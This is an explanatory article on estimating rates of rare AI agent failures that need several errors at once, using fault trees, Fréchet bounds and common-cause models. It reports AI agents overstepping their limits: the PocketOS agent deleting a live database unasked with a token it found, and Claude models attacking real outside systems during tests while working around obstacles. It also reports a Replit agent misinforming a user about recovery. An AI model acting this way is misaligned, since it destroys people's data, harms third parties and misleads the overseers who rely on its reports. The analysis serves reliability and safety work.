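# Estimating the rate of rare AI agent failures that need several mistakes at once

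## What a conjunctive failure is and why its rate is hard to measure

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, such as by running commands, editing files, or querying databases, and chooses each next step based on the results. Agents make mistakes often, but most do little lasting harm because a permission check blocks the command or a backup restores the file. A conjunctive failure happens only if several mistakes occur together. Even if each mistake is common enough to count in a few hundred tests, the combination may be so rare that thousands of tests never produce it. An agent in wide use can still fail this way every day.

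Average scores hide failures of this kind. Benchmarks usually report the share of tasks an agent completes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this figure lumps a badly formatted answer together with a deleted file. In one of its examples, a coding assistant from the software company Replit wiped a live company database in July 2025 despite instructions not to. Older safety-critical industries set separate targets for the worst cases. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, aims for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

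### Terms and an invented example

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, treats an agent as a model plus its harness, the software that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its tool calls. A failure rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model and harness. A run is one execution of an agent on a task from start to end, and a trajectory is the step-by-step record of a run. The same agent acts differently from one run of a task to the next, so it makes sense to ask how often something goes wrong.

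A component error is a single kind of mistake or fault whose rate an evaluator can measure on its own. Its marginal rate is the share of runs in which it occurs, whatever else happens in them. The joint rate of several component errors is the share of runs in which they all occur.

Consider a company whose agent does routine maintenance on its servers. The company and all the numbers are inventions. In any one run the agent may make three errors:

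- A: it acts on an unchecked guess about which system it is in (5% of runs).
- B: it uses a credential not meant for the task (10% of runs).
- C: it removes the backup (2% of runs).

The company loses its data only if three things happen in the same run: the agent is wrong about which environment it is in, it has a stray credential, and the backup is missing. If the agent knows where it is, it deletes only test data. Without the credential, it lacks permission to delete anything that matters, and with a backup, the company restores what it lost.

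The obvious estimate is the independence product, which multiplies the marginal rates: 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or one run in 10,000. It equals the joint rate if the errors are independent, meaning that the presence of some of them doesn't change the chance of the others. If so, a million runs a day would produce about 100 losses a day.

### Any error or every error

Multiplying rates is also standard practice for a different kind of failure, an any-error failure, in which a chain fails if any one of its steps fails. If the steps are independent, the chain's chance of success is the product of the steps' success rates. For an agent that passes 75% of its attempts at a task, Anthropic calculates the chance of passing three times out of three in the same way, as 0.75³, or about 42%.

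If an agent passes a single task at a steady 75% rate and its runs are independent, its chance of passing three out of three is 0.75³, or 42%. But suppose the 75% is an average over many tasks, and the agent always passes three quarters of them and never passes the rest. For a task picked at random, the chance of three passes is then 75%, so 42% is too low. Treating the runs as independent also gives too low a chance of three failures out of three, which is a conjunctive failure. It gives 0.25³, or 1.6%, but the true figure is 25%, which is 16 times higher.

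Both misjudgements have one cause. The failures are positively dependent: they occur together more often than independence would have it, here because some tasks are simply too hard for the agent. For two errors the size of the effect is easy to write down, as Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, do for pairs of agents. Let Cov be the covariance of A and B, the amount by which their joint rate exceeds the product of their marginal rates. Then

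P(A and B) = P(A)P(B) + Cov

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B) − Cov

Positive dependence raises the chance of both errors and lowers the chance of at least one by the same amount. The change matters more for the joint rate because that rate is smaller. In the invented company, if A and B were independent, both would occur in 0.5% of runs and at least one in 14.5%. If they instead occur together in 2% of runs, the any-error rate drops only to 13%, while the joint rate is four times what it would be under independence.

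A claim that correlated errors are harmless may be correct for the particular agent pipeline being studied. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) studies a system that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. A miss at either stage counts as a failure, so positive dependence between misses lowers the failure rate. Li proves that positive dependence raises the failure rate in a redundant system, which fails only when every part fails, and calls this contrast dependence duality.

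Li warns that with three or more errors, positive correlation between every pair does not establish whether the product of the individual error rates is too low or too high. Suppose A and B coincide in 1% of the company's runs, A and C in 0.5%, and B and C in 0.5%. Independence would give 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.2%, so each pair is positively correlated. It is still possible that no run ever contains all three errors and the company never loses anything. The product cannot be too high if B is at least as likely after A as it is overall, and C is at least as likely after A and B together as it is overall. Pairwise data cannot establish the condition on C.

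### What the marginal rates allow

The marginal rates of the errors limit their joint rate to a range, even when nobody knows how the errors depend on one another. The ends of that range are called the Fréchet bounds.

The upper bound on the joint rate is the smallest of the individual rates of A, B and C, which is 2% here. This is because every run that contains all three also contains the rarest one.

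For the lower bound, look at the runs that escape disaster. Each of them lacks at least one of the errors. The share lacking A is 95%, the share lacking B is 90%, and the share lacking C is 98%. The share lacking at least one can be no larger than the sum of these, so the joint rate is at least 1 minus that sum. In general, for m errors with marginal rates p₁ to pₘ,

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ joint rate ≤ min(p₁, …, pₘ).

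For the company the left side is max(0, 0.17 − 2), which is 0. Bhardwaj and colleagues note, for the same inequality applied to successes, that both ends can actually occur, so nobody can tighten the range without further information. The lower end is useless for rare errors because, with three errors, it rises above 0 only when the marginal rates average more than two thirds.

The truth can thus lie anywhere from 0 to 2%, and 2% is 200 times the independence product. At a million runs a day, that is the difference between 100 losses and 20,000. The any-error rate is far less sensitive to the same uncertainty:

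| How the errors fall across runs | At least one error | All three errors |
|---|---|---|
| No two ever share a run | 17% | 0 |
| Independent | 16.2% | 0.01% |
| Overlap as large as possible | 10% | 2% |

A wrong guess about how much the mistakes depend on each other throws off the estimated rate of making at least one mistake by a factor of less than two, but it can throw off the estimated rate of conjunctive failure by a factor of 200.

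A simple mechanism can produce the top of the range. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies dangerous tasks that an agent completes only by passing every milestone in a series. It describes a hidden variable that is "on" with probability r for a whole series of attempts. Suppose there are two milestones, and every attempt succeeds exactly when the variable is on. Testing either milestone alone then shows a pass rate of r, and the rate of passing both is also r, whereas independence would predict r². If r is 5%, the agent passes both 5% of the time, compared with the 0.25% predicted by independence.

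In the company's case, the hidden variable might be a stale label that makes the live server look like a test machine. An agent that reads the label guesses wrongly about which machine it is on, and is then more likely to use any credential that works and to delete a backup that looks like clutter. One mistake can also make another less likely, for example if trying to touch a backup triggers a warning that names the system. How strongly real errors depend on one another has to be measured, and experiments on pairs of agents have found strong positive dependence.

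### The exact formula

There is a formula for the joint rate that needs no assumption about dependence. The chain rule of probability gives

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

P(B given A) is the share of runs with A that also have B, so multiplying it by P(A) gives the share of all runs that have both. Multiplying that by P(C given A and B) gives the share that have all three. If the mistakes are independent, the conditional rates equal the marginal ones. But suppose A occurs in 5% of runs, B in 40% of the runs with A, and C in 25% of the runs with both. The joint rate is then 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.25, or 0.5%, which is fifty times the rate under independence with the same marginal rates.

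The last factor, P(C given A and B), is now the hard one to measure, because an evaluator needs runs in which A and B have both happened. If A and B are independent, one run in 200 qualifies, so collecting 100 such runs takes about 20,000 runs.

An evaluator can avoid the wait by placing the agent in a prepared state, with the wrong guess and the stray credential already in its history. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues analyse tests of this type and state that their guarantees hold only if the success rate measured from the prepared state is at least as high as the rate after every history that could lead there in real use. The tests do not check this condition. As the hidden variable shows, it is not enough for the measured rate to be at least as high as the average across those histories.

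Their work also shows that the risk depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases, which the word "run" can leave unclear. Suppose a task has k milestones, the agent passes each with a small probability p, and it makes N attempts. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the chance of completing the task is roughly N × pᵏ. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, the chance is roughly (N × p)ᵏ / k!, which is usually far larger. In one of their calculations, an evaluator tests four milestones ten times each and sees no success. The evaluator can then conclude with 97.5% confidence that the completion risk is at most 1% for up to 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but for only 10 attempts if they erase none.

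The same thing could happen to the company. If one run removes the backup on Monday and nobody notices, any run on Tuesday will lose the data if A and B both occur. If A and B are independent, that happens in 0.5% of runs, fifty times the product of 0.01%. The 0.01% figure is correct only if each run starts with the backup in place.

### What a clean record excludes

The remaining option is to ignore the components, run the agent many times and count the disasters. The count will usually be zero, and the question is how much we can infer about the failure rate from that.

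If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. At any higher rate, n clean runs would be even less likely. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The limit is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications in their series of operations. They give the rule for n above 30.

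To bound the company's loss rate at 0.01%, an evaluator needs 3/0.0001 = 30,000 runs with no losses. Evaluations of agents tend to be much smaller. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, mention one from 2025 with no failures in 2,800 runs, and remark that "zero is not a rate". Such a record excludes only rates above about 0.11%. It would help the company by lowering the top of the Fréchet range from 2% to about 0.11%, but that is still eleven times the independence product and, at a million runs a day, would allow more than a thousand losses daily. If the true rate were 0.01%, an evaluation of 2,800 runs would show no failures about three times in four.

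*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests that try to provoke harmful output from a model. If none of 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, produces harmful output, the upper limit on the harm rate is 0.57%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 2,995 clean prompts. Kaur also calculates that if the harm rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, 520 clean prompts multiply the odds in favour of the higher rate by 0.77, which hardly shifts belief. A few hundred prompts are much more informative about harms that occur at a rate of 1%.

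All these figures assume roughly independent trials, and repeated runs of the same few tasks are a poor substitute. An evaluator can reach 2,800 runs by repeating 28 tasks 100 times each. If the company's errors coincide only on servers with a stale label, and one task in a thousand involves such a server, 28 randomly chosen tasks will miss the problem 97% of the time, no matter how often each is repeated.

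Estimating the rate takes even more runs than bounding it. The relative error of an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of failures seen, so a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 failures. Around 5,000 runs would produce 100 cases of C, the rarest of the company's three errors, and more than enough of A and B. Estimating the rate of the loss itself with the same precision, at a rate of 0.01%, takes a million runs. Reichherzer and colleagues note that, in general, the number of runs needed for a fixed relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure rate. They address this by sampling from an altered model in which the failure is common and then correcting for the alteration.

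## The PocketOS database deletion: drawing a fault tree

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports an outage of more than 30 hours. Several things had to go wrong for this to happen, and both PocketOS and its cloud provider published accounts of them, so the case is good practice for breaking a disaster down into component errors.

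### What happened

Most of this account comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder, Crane, posted the day after the deletion. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system where developers try out changes without affecting customers. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed an API token to do this, a string of characters that lets a program send commands to an online service, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task.

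PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane writes that the company had no idea the same token could delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single delete command, which Railway carried out without asking for confirmation, and the volume turned out to hold the live customer data. Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the command deleted those too. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, and on Saturday morning rental firms had no record of who the customers at their counters were.

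Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine, that the token had the widest access Railway offers, and that the command took effect at once, although a customer who deleted the same volume on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. He disputes Crane's claim that nobody could restrict tokens to one environment, saying that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the setup process led users towards the broadest. He also writes that the backups only looked unavailable, and that Railway keeps further copies off site. Railway's documentation is closer to Crane's account, since *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

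Railway restored the deleted data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

We know about the staging task, the credential mismatch, the unrelated file, the token's original purpose and the agent's explanation only from Crane's account. Crane asked the agent afterwards why it had deleted the database, and it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such an explanation from its training data and the conversation. The explanation may be right, but it is weak evidence of what caused the command. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

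### From the disaster down to the errors

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a disaster and works backwards to the faults that would be enough to cause it. Rausand (2005) traces the method to Bell Telephone Laboratories, which used it in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) calls the disaster the "top event" and the faults at the bottom of the tree "basic events". Here the basic events are the component errors.

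Gates connect the levels. An AND gate represents a conjunctive failure, which requires all the events below it, and an OR gate represents an any-error failure, which requires only one.

The analyst has to choose the top event first, and the choice changes the tree. PocketOS went more than a day without access to its current data, so that is the top event used here. The company did not lose its data permanently. A tree for permanent loss would need one more input, the failure of Railway's off-site copies.

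The analyst must also decide how far down the tree to go. In *Fault Tree Handbook*, written for the US nuclear regulator, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) advise anyone who wants a probability to stop at component failures for which they can get data. For an agent, "tries to delete something nobody asked it to delete" is a sensible place to stop, since an evaluator can count how often it happens in test runs.

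A tree for PocketOS might look like this:

- Top event: the company cannot reach its current data for more than a day (AND)
  - The live volume disappears (AND)
    - S: the agent takes a destructive shortcut, trying to delete the volume unasked
    - T: the agent can reach a token with the power to delete it
    - D: the provider deletes at once, with no confirmation or delay
  - The company has no recent backup that it can restore (OR)
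    - V: the backups are on the same volume
    - N: nobody made any recent backups

N played no part on 24 April. It is in the tree because it would have had the same effect as V.

A cut set is any combination of basic events that causes the top event, and a minimal cut set is one from which nothing can be left out. Writing AND as multiplication and OR as addition, the tree becomes

S × T × D × (V + N) = (S × T × D × V) + (S × T × D × N).

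The fault tree has two minimal cut sets, and the first is what happened to PocketOS. Both contain four events, so no single error could have caused the outage. A minimal cut set with only one event would be the first thing to fix.

To calculate the probability of the top event, Stamatelatos and colleagues multiply the probabilities within each minimal cut set and add the results. The addition is a good approximation when the events are rare. The multiplication is the independence product again and has the same weaknesses, so nuclear engineers added common-cause models to their fault trees.

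### Which error is most worth removing

Suppose many companies use an agent with a provider that always deletes at once, so that D is certain and drops out of the calculation. Call each company's installation, with its servers, tokens and backups, a deployment. All the figures are invented:

- The agent takes a destructive shortcut in 1% of runs.
- An over-powerful token lies within its reach in 10% of deployments.
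- The backups are on the same volume in 5% of deployments.

If these are independent, the average rate of loss is 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 5 losses per 100,000 runs. If a further 1% of deployments make no backups at all, the two backup fault rates add, because no deployment can have both faults. The total is then 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.00006, or 6 losses per 100,000 runs.

An importance measure ranks the basic events by their effect on that total. The two simplest recalculate it with one event's probability set to 0, then to 1, while everything else stays the same:

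| Component error | Rate | Losses per 100,000 runs if it never occurs | Losses per 100,000 runs if it always occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive shortcut | 1% | 0 | 600 |
| Over-powerful token | 10% | 0 | 60 |
| Backups on the same volume | 5% | 1 | 100 |
| No backups made | 1% | 5 | 100 |

The drop from 6 to the figure in the third column is the risk reduction worth, the most anyone could gain by removing the error. The rise from 6 to the figure in the last column is the risk achievement worth. Adding the two gives Birnbaum's measure, the sensitivity of the total to that error's rate. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the total that comes from cut sets containing the error. It is 100% for the shortcut and the token, 83% for backups on the same volume and 17% for missing backups.

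The shortcut and the token tie for the highest risk reduction worth because both appear in every cut set. The token is the better target because it is easier to eliminate. Better training or instructions might halve the shortcut rate, which would halve the losses, while replacing every over-powerful token would bring them to zero. The shortcut's high risk achievement worth is a reason to keep measuring its rate, since a new model version that takes more shortcuts would raise the losses in proportion.

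Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses, fewer than 20% of the basic events accounted for more than 90% of the top event's probability. When contributions differ that much, poor data usually doesn't change how the events rank, so the ranking can be useful even if nobody trusts the estimate of the top event's probability.

### Mistakes in a run and conditions that stand

The average of 1 in 20,000 combines deployments with different risks. From here on, the estimates exclude deployments that make no backups. The shortcut is a mistake that the agent can make or avoid in each run. The token and the location of the backups are standing conditions, which hold for every run in a deployment until somebody changes them.

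If the two conditions are independent, 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of deployments have both, or 1 in 200. In such a deployment, the loss needs only the shortcut, so it happens in 1 in 100 runs. Over 100 runs, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. In the other 199 of every 200 deployments, this loss cannot happen. The average across all deployments is still 1 loss in 20,000 runs, but no single deployment has that rate.

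The distinction also changes how many deployments lose data. If all three errors arose afresh in every run, about 4.9% of deployments would have at least one loss in their first 1,000 runs. If two of the errors were standing conditions, the figure would be 0.5%, but nearly all of those deployments would lose their data several times if they restored it each time and changed nothing else.

Most of the cut set at PocketOS was in place before the run began. The token was in the file with its full powers, the provider's interface carried out deletions immediately, and the backups were on the volume. By Crane's account, the agent supplied the rest in a few seconds. In their foreword, Stamatelatos and colleagues warn of disasters that emerge from several common and nearly harmless events, and say these are often worse for safety than rare single mishaps. The token in its forgotten file fits that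 description, because it was harmless as long as nothing used it.

Standing conditions are easier to measure than an agent's mistakes because nobody has to run the agent. An administrator can look up what a token is allowed to do and where the backups are. If a company finds both conditions, its failure rate is the shortcut rate of 1%, which a few hundred test runs can detect.

The longer a standing condition goes unnoticed, the more common it is. Stamatelatos and colleagues approximate the chance that standby equipment is faulty at a given moment as half the fault rate times the interval between inspections. By that formula, if 1% of deployments acquire an over-powerful token each month and administrators check every 20 months, roughly 10% have one at any given time. Monthly checks would lower that to about 0.5%, and losses would also fall by a factor of 20.

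There is less reason to think the conditions are independent. Both of PocketOS's conditions came from the same provider. Its setup process steered customers towards broad tokens, and its documentation's warning about backups applies to volumes in general. If every invented deployment with backups on the same volume as its data also had an over-powerful token, 1 in 20 deployments would be exposed instead of 1 in 200, and the average loss rate would be 1 in 2,000 runs.

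### An agent that looks for a way round

So far the tree treats the token as something the agent either has or lacks. But Crane describes an agent that met an obstacle and went looking for a token. If there are n possible routes past a barrier, and each is open with probability p independently of the others, a thorough search fails only if all of them are closed. The chance of finding a way through is

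1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each route is independently open 10% of the time, the chance that at least one is open is 10% with one route, 41% with five and 65% with ten. In the fault tree, having ten routes turns a single basic event into an OR gate with ten inputs. In a hypothetical deployment with ten places where an over-powerful token might be found, the average loss rate rises from 1 in 20,000 runs to about 1 in 3,100.

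This weakens the case for removing the token. If the agent has only one place to look for a token, removing it ends the losses. If there are ten, securing one lowers the agent's chance of success from 65% to 61%, and the losses fall by only 6%. Importance measures don't account for this because they set one event to zero and hold everything else constant, while an agent that finds no token in one file can go on to the next. Limiting what any token can do, or delaying every deletion by 48 hours as Railway has since done, works better because it covers all the routes.

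The formula assumes that the routes are independent. If one default setting makes either all ten tokens powerful or none of them, the chance of finding a powerful one stays at 10%, the same as with a single token. Search also affects only the barriers between the agent and its goal. An agent that isn't trying to destroy backups won't search for a deployment's weakest backup, so V stays at 5%.

The measured shortcut rate also depends on how often the test includes obstacles. Suppose a credential fails in 5% of runs, and the agent takes a destructive shortcut in 20% of those runs and never otherwise. The overall rate is 1%, but a test in which every credential works would give an estimate of zero. A failed credential also leads the agent to search for a token, so runs with one error are more likely to have the other.

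### When the test setup is a component

In a second set of cases, the conditions already in place were those of a safety test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' real systems. All four happened during exercises in which the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told that there was no internet access, but there was. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment.

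A short tree covers them:

- Top event: a model enters a real outside system during a test (AND)
  - The test environment can reach the internet
  - The safeguards against cyberattacks are off
  - The model attacks a system outside the exercise (OR)
    - It treats a real system as part of a simulation
    - It recognises the system as real but assumes that it is a permitted target

The first two inputs were standing conditions. The second was deliberate, since testers normally switch these safeguards off to see what a model can do. Anthropic believes isolating the environments would have prevented the incidents, and it found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. This fits an AND gate, where removing either input prevents the failure.

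Anthropic's data show a similar gap between the average and the exposed case. In a first review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have got internet access, Anthropic found three incidents involving six runs, or about 1 run in 23,500. Four of the six were repeats of a single exercise, and the model attacked the same target in all four. In a simulated reconstruction, one of the models involved, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. The figures are not directly comparable, because the reconstructed task had no solution within the permitted limits and the first review missed a fourth incident. Still, they suggest that the average was low mainly because few runs put the model in a situation like the reconstructed one.

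Searching for workarounds also contributed. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and Mythos 5 spent most of its run trying one way after another to get around the same obstacle.

The wording of a basic event affects which cases the tree covers. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, the testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and it took unauthorised actions there too. The tree covers both cases if its first input is "can reach the internet" rather than "misconfiguration", which would miss the second.

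### What a tree drawn afterwards cannot show

In hindsight, every basic event looks like an obvious error. Vesely and colleagues call a decision good if it turned out well and correct if it was reasonable given what was known at the time. On Crane's account, keeping a token for managing web domains in a file was a correct decision that turned out badly. An analyst drawing the tree a week before the deletion might not have included the stored token.

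The tree also follows the route this disaster took, and any tree contains only the faults its analyst thought of. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had wiped the data inside a database asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS got. A reply said the two cases were very different, because PocketOS had lost a whole volume and Railway keeps safeguards for that. Wiping the contents doesn't require permission to delete volumes, so it bypasses T and D. The July 2025 incident in which a Replit agent wiped a database suggests another fault to add. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told the user that restoring the data would not work, and the user then recovered it by hand. If he had believed the agent, its bad advice would have been another way to end up without a backup.

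A fault tree also can't establish that an error was necessary just because it was present. The record of the Mythos 5 run is full of statements that the model's surroundings were simulated. Correcting that belief with ordinary evidence would have prevented little, even though an analyst would naturally enter it as a cause. Anthropic tested this by restarting the model from points within the run, after editing the record to contain stronger signs that the systems were real. At one of these points, the share of restarts in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went on with the harmful plan about as often as before, in roughly 45% of restarts. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped the planned step. The accounts by Crane and Abdelwahab contain no comparable experiment, so it is unknown whether the PocketOS agent would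 have held back if it had checked the volume.

Finally, a fault tree drawn from a disaster doesn't show how often each component error occurs. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, has an entry for the PocketOS deletion but none for the runs where an agent tried the same thing and found no token, or where a company restored a good backup the same afternoon. Every component error is present in 100% of the disasters that followed this route, so an evaluator who wants the real rates also has to count the runs that did little or no harm.

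## The Reactor Safety Study: failures with a common cause

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission set out to estimate how often a power reactor's core would melt, a disaster that, unlike the one in the PocketOS fault tree, had not yet happened. By 1975 American reactors of the types in question had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. By the rule of three, that record rules out only rates above about 1.5% per reactor per year. But pumps, valves and operators had failed often enough to leave records, so a team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated the rate of a melt from those records.

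The Commission's successor, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. The NRC calls it the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do. Rasmussen's team wanted to estimate the risk to the public realistically and compare it with the risks from fires, dam failures and air crashes.

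### How event trees and fault trees fit together

An event tree works forwards from an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, whereas a fault tree works backwards from a disaster. The event tree branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. Rasmussen's team used event trees to lay out the possible accidents and fault trees to calculate the chance of failure at each branch.

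*Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a small event tree. After a pipe bursts, the reactor has to shut down, at least one of two pumps has to replace the lost water, and another system then has to carry heat away. On one path to core damage, both pumps fail. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years and each pump fails 1% of the time (these numbers are invented). If the failures are independent, this path has a rate of 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10 million per reactor-year.

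An event tree is a diagram of the chain rule of probability. The number on the second pump's branch should be the chance that it fails given that the pipe has burst and the first pump has failed. An analyst who enters the pump's standalone failure rate of 1% has assumed that its failure is independent of those events, but the diagram doesn't show that assumption.

Rasmussen's team screened thousands of paths and estimated the total rate of core melts at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors they expected by about 1980, that meant one melt in 200 years. They expected most melts to kill nobody, and estimated the rate of accidents with 1,000 or more early deaths at 1 in 100 million per reactor per year. They estimated that their probabilities were uncertain by a factor of 5 in either direction.

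### The fire at Browns Ferry

Reactors have redundant sets of safety equipment that can do the same job, so cooling fails only if every set fails. On 22 March 1975, while Rasmussen's team was revising its draft, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several sets at once.

The NRC's *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975) describes how the fire started. Workers had opened a sealed hole in a wall to run more cables through it. They plugged the gap with a temporary material and held a candle to it to check for air leaks, and the material caught fire. The workers fought the flames on their side of the wall, but a draught carried the fire through to the other side, where it damaged control cables for two reactors before anyone noticed.

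The cables burned for about seven and a half hours, according to the NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013), and the fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and many of Unit 2's. Nuclear Engineering International reports that circuits failed in both of the plant's redundant safety divisions. A fault tree listing only each pump's faults would have treated the divisions as independent, but a single fire could reach the cables of both. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) pointed out in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the plant had broken the rules for keeping such cables apart.

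The relief valve failures also shared a common cause. Operators needed the valves to keep the pressure low enough for improvised pumps to supply water. Seven of the eleven valves failed early in the fire and the other four after five and a half hours, which left only one usable pump, which could not supply enough water. Staff repaired the valves in time to save the core.

The last four valves failed because the tank of compressed air they shared had run out. In an appendix on the fire, Rasmussen's team treated the timing of the failure as random and calculated a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues remark that, by the same formula, a car that has gone 250 miles on one tank of petrol has a 15% chance of going 500 on the next.

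### The beta factor

The simplest way to put shared causes into a fault tree is the beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers developed in the 1970s. Suppose two identical components each fail with probability Q, and a share β of each one's failures has a cause that also takes out its twin. The two can fail together through a shared cause, with probability βQ, or each for its own reasons, with probability ((1 − β)Q)². So, approximately,

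joint rate = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

With Q = 1% and β = 0.1, this is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.108%, nearly eleven times the independence product of 0.01%. In the invented event tree, the frequency of the path where both pumps fail rises from 1 in 10 million per year to about 1 in 925,000 per year. The formula gives the independence product when β is 0 and Q, the upper Fréchet bound, when β is 1.

More than 90% of the 0.108% comes from the shared cause. Making the components more reliable increases that share, because the first term falls in proportion to Q and the second in proportion to its square. If Q drops to 0.1%, the joint rate is about a hundred times the independence product. Adding more copies doesn't help much either:

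| β | Two components, each failing 1% of the time, both fail | Three such components all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 0.01 | 0.020% | 0.010% |
| 0.1 | 0.108% | 0.100% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |

Adding a third component makes total failure a hundred times rarer if failures are independent, but lowers its rate by only about 7% if β is 0.1. In the table, a shared cause always hits every copy. Later versions of the model have extra parameters for causes that hit only some copies.

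Analysts estimate β from operating records when they can. If a record contains 180 failures of one component alone and 10 events in which both failed, 20 of the 200 component failures were in shared events, so β is 0.1. A record of 18 lone failures and one shared event gives the same estimate, but with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.003 to 0.4. Because shared failures are rare, analysts pool records from many plants and have to judge which events could happen at their own. Without records, they use a generic value, often around 0.1, or score the design on a checklist of defences such as physical separation and different manufacturers.

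An analyst who estimates β from one system's own record learns nothing new about that system's joint failure rate, because the estimate comes from counting its joint failures. The model is useful when a β estimated from similar systems with longer records also applies to the system being studied.

The three errors in the invented company are different kinds of mistake, but the idea still applies. Suppose a tenth of the cases of C, the removed backup, come from a cause that also produces A and B, such as the stale label on the live server. This cause alone leads to a loss in 0.2% of runs. If the remaining errors are independent, they coincide in 4.8% × 9.8% × 1.8%, or 0.0085% of runs. The total is about 0.21%, or about 2,100 losses a day at a million runs a day. This is 21 times the rate expected if all three errors were independent. An evaluation of 2,800 runs with no losses would rule out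 a β above about 0.05.

A common cause also reduces the number of warnings the company gets for each failure. If its errors are independent, about 77 runs contain exactly two of them for every run that contains all three, and each of those 77 runs is a chance to notice the danger. With β at 0.1, there are only three or four such runs for each failure.

### The Lewis review

In 1977 the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review WASH-1400. The group found the method sound and recommended using it more widely, but said the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, partly because it handled common causes badly. They could not tell whether the rate of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low.

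Their sharpest criticism was of how Rasmussen's team calculated the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to slide into the core and stop the reaction. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 times. The team got a lower estimate of 10⁻¹² by assuming that the rods fail independently, and an upper estimate of 10⁻⁶ by assuming that all three fail in 1% of the cases where one does (a β of 0.01). They then multiplied the two estimates and took the square root, to get 10⁻⁹.

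Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". The ordinary average of the same two estimates is 500 times higher, so the answer depended mostly on the choice of average. The company would have the same problem. Its independence product is 0.01% and its upper Fréchet bound is 2%, so the square-root method gives 0.14% and the ordinary average gives 1%. Neither method uses any information about how the errors depend on each other. Where data are too few, Lewis and colleagues preferred to give only bounds, without a single estimate.

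They preferred an estimate by NRC staff that started from one actual failure. A test had shown that a German reactor's entire emergency shutdown system did not work, the only such case in 659 reactor-years. If faults go undiscovered for an average of two weeks with monthly testing, the system would fail about 6 of every 100,000 times it was needed. This is four to five times the estimate in WASH-1400.

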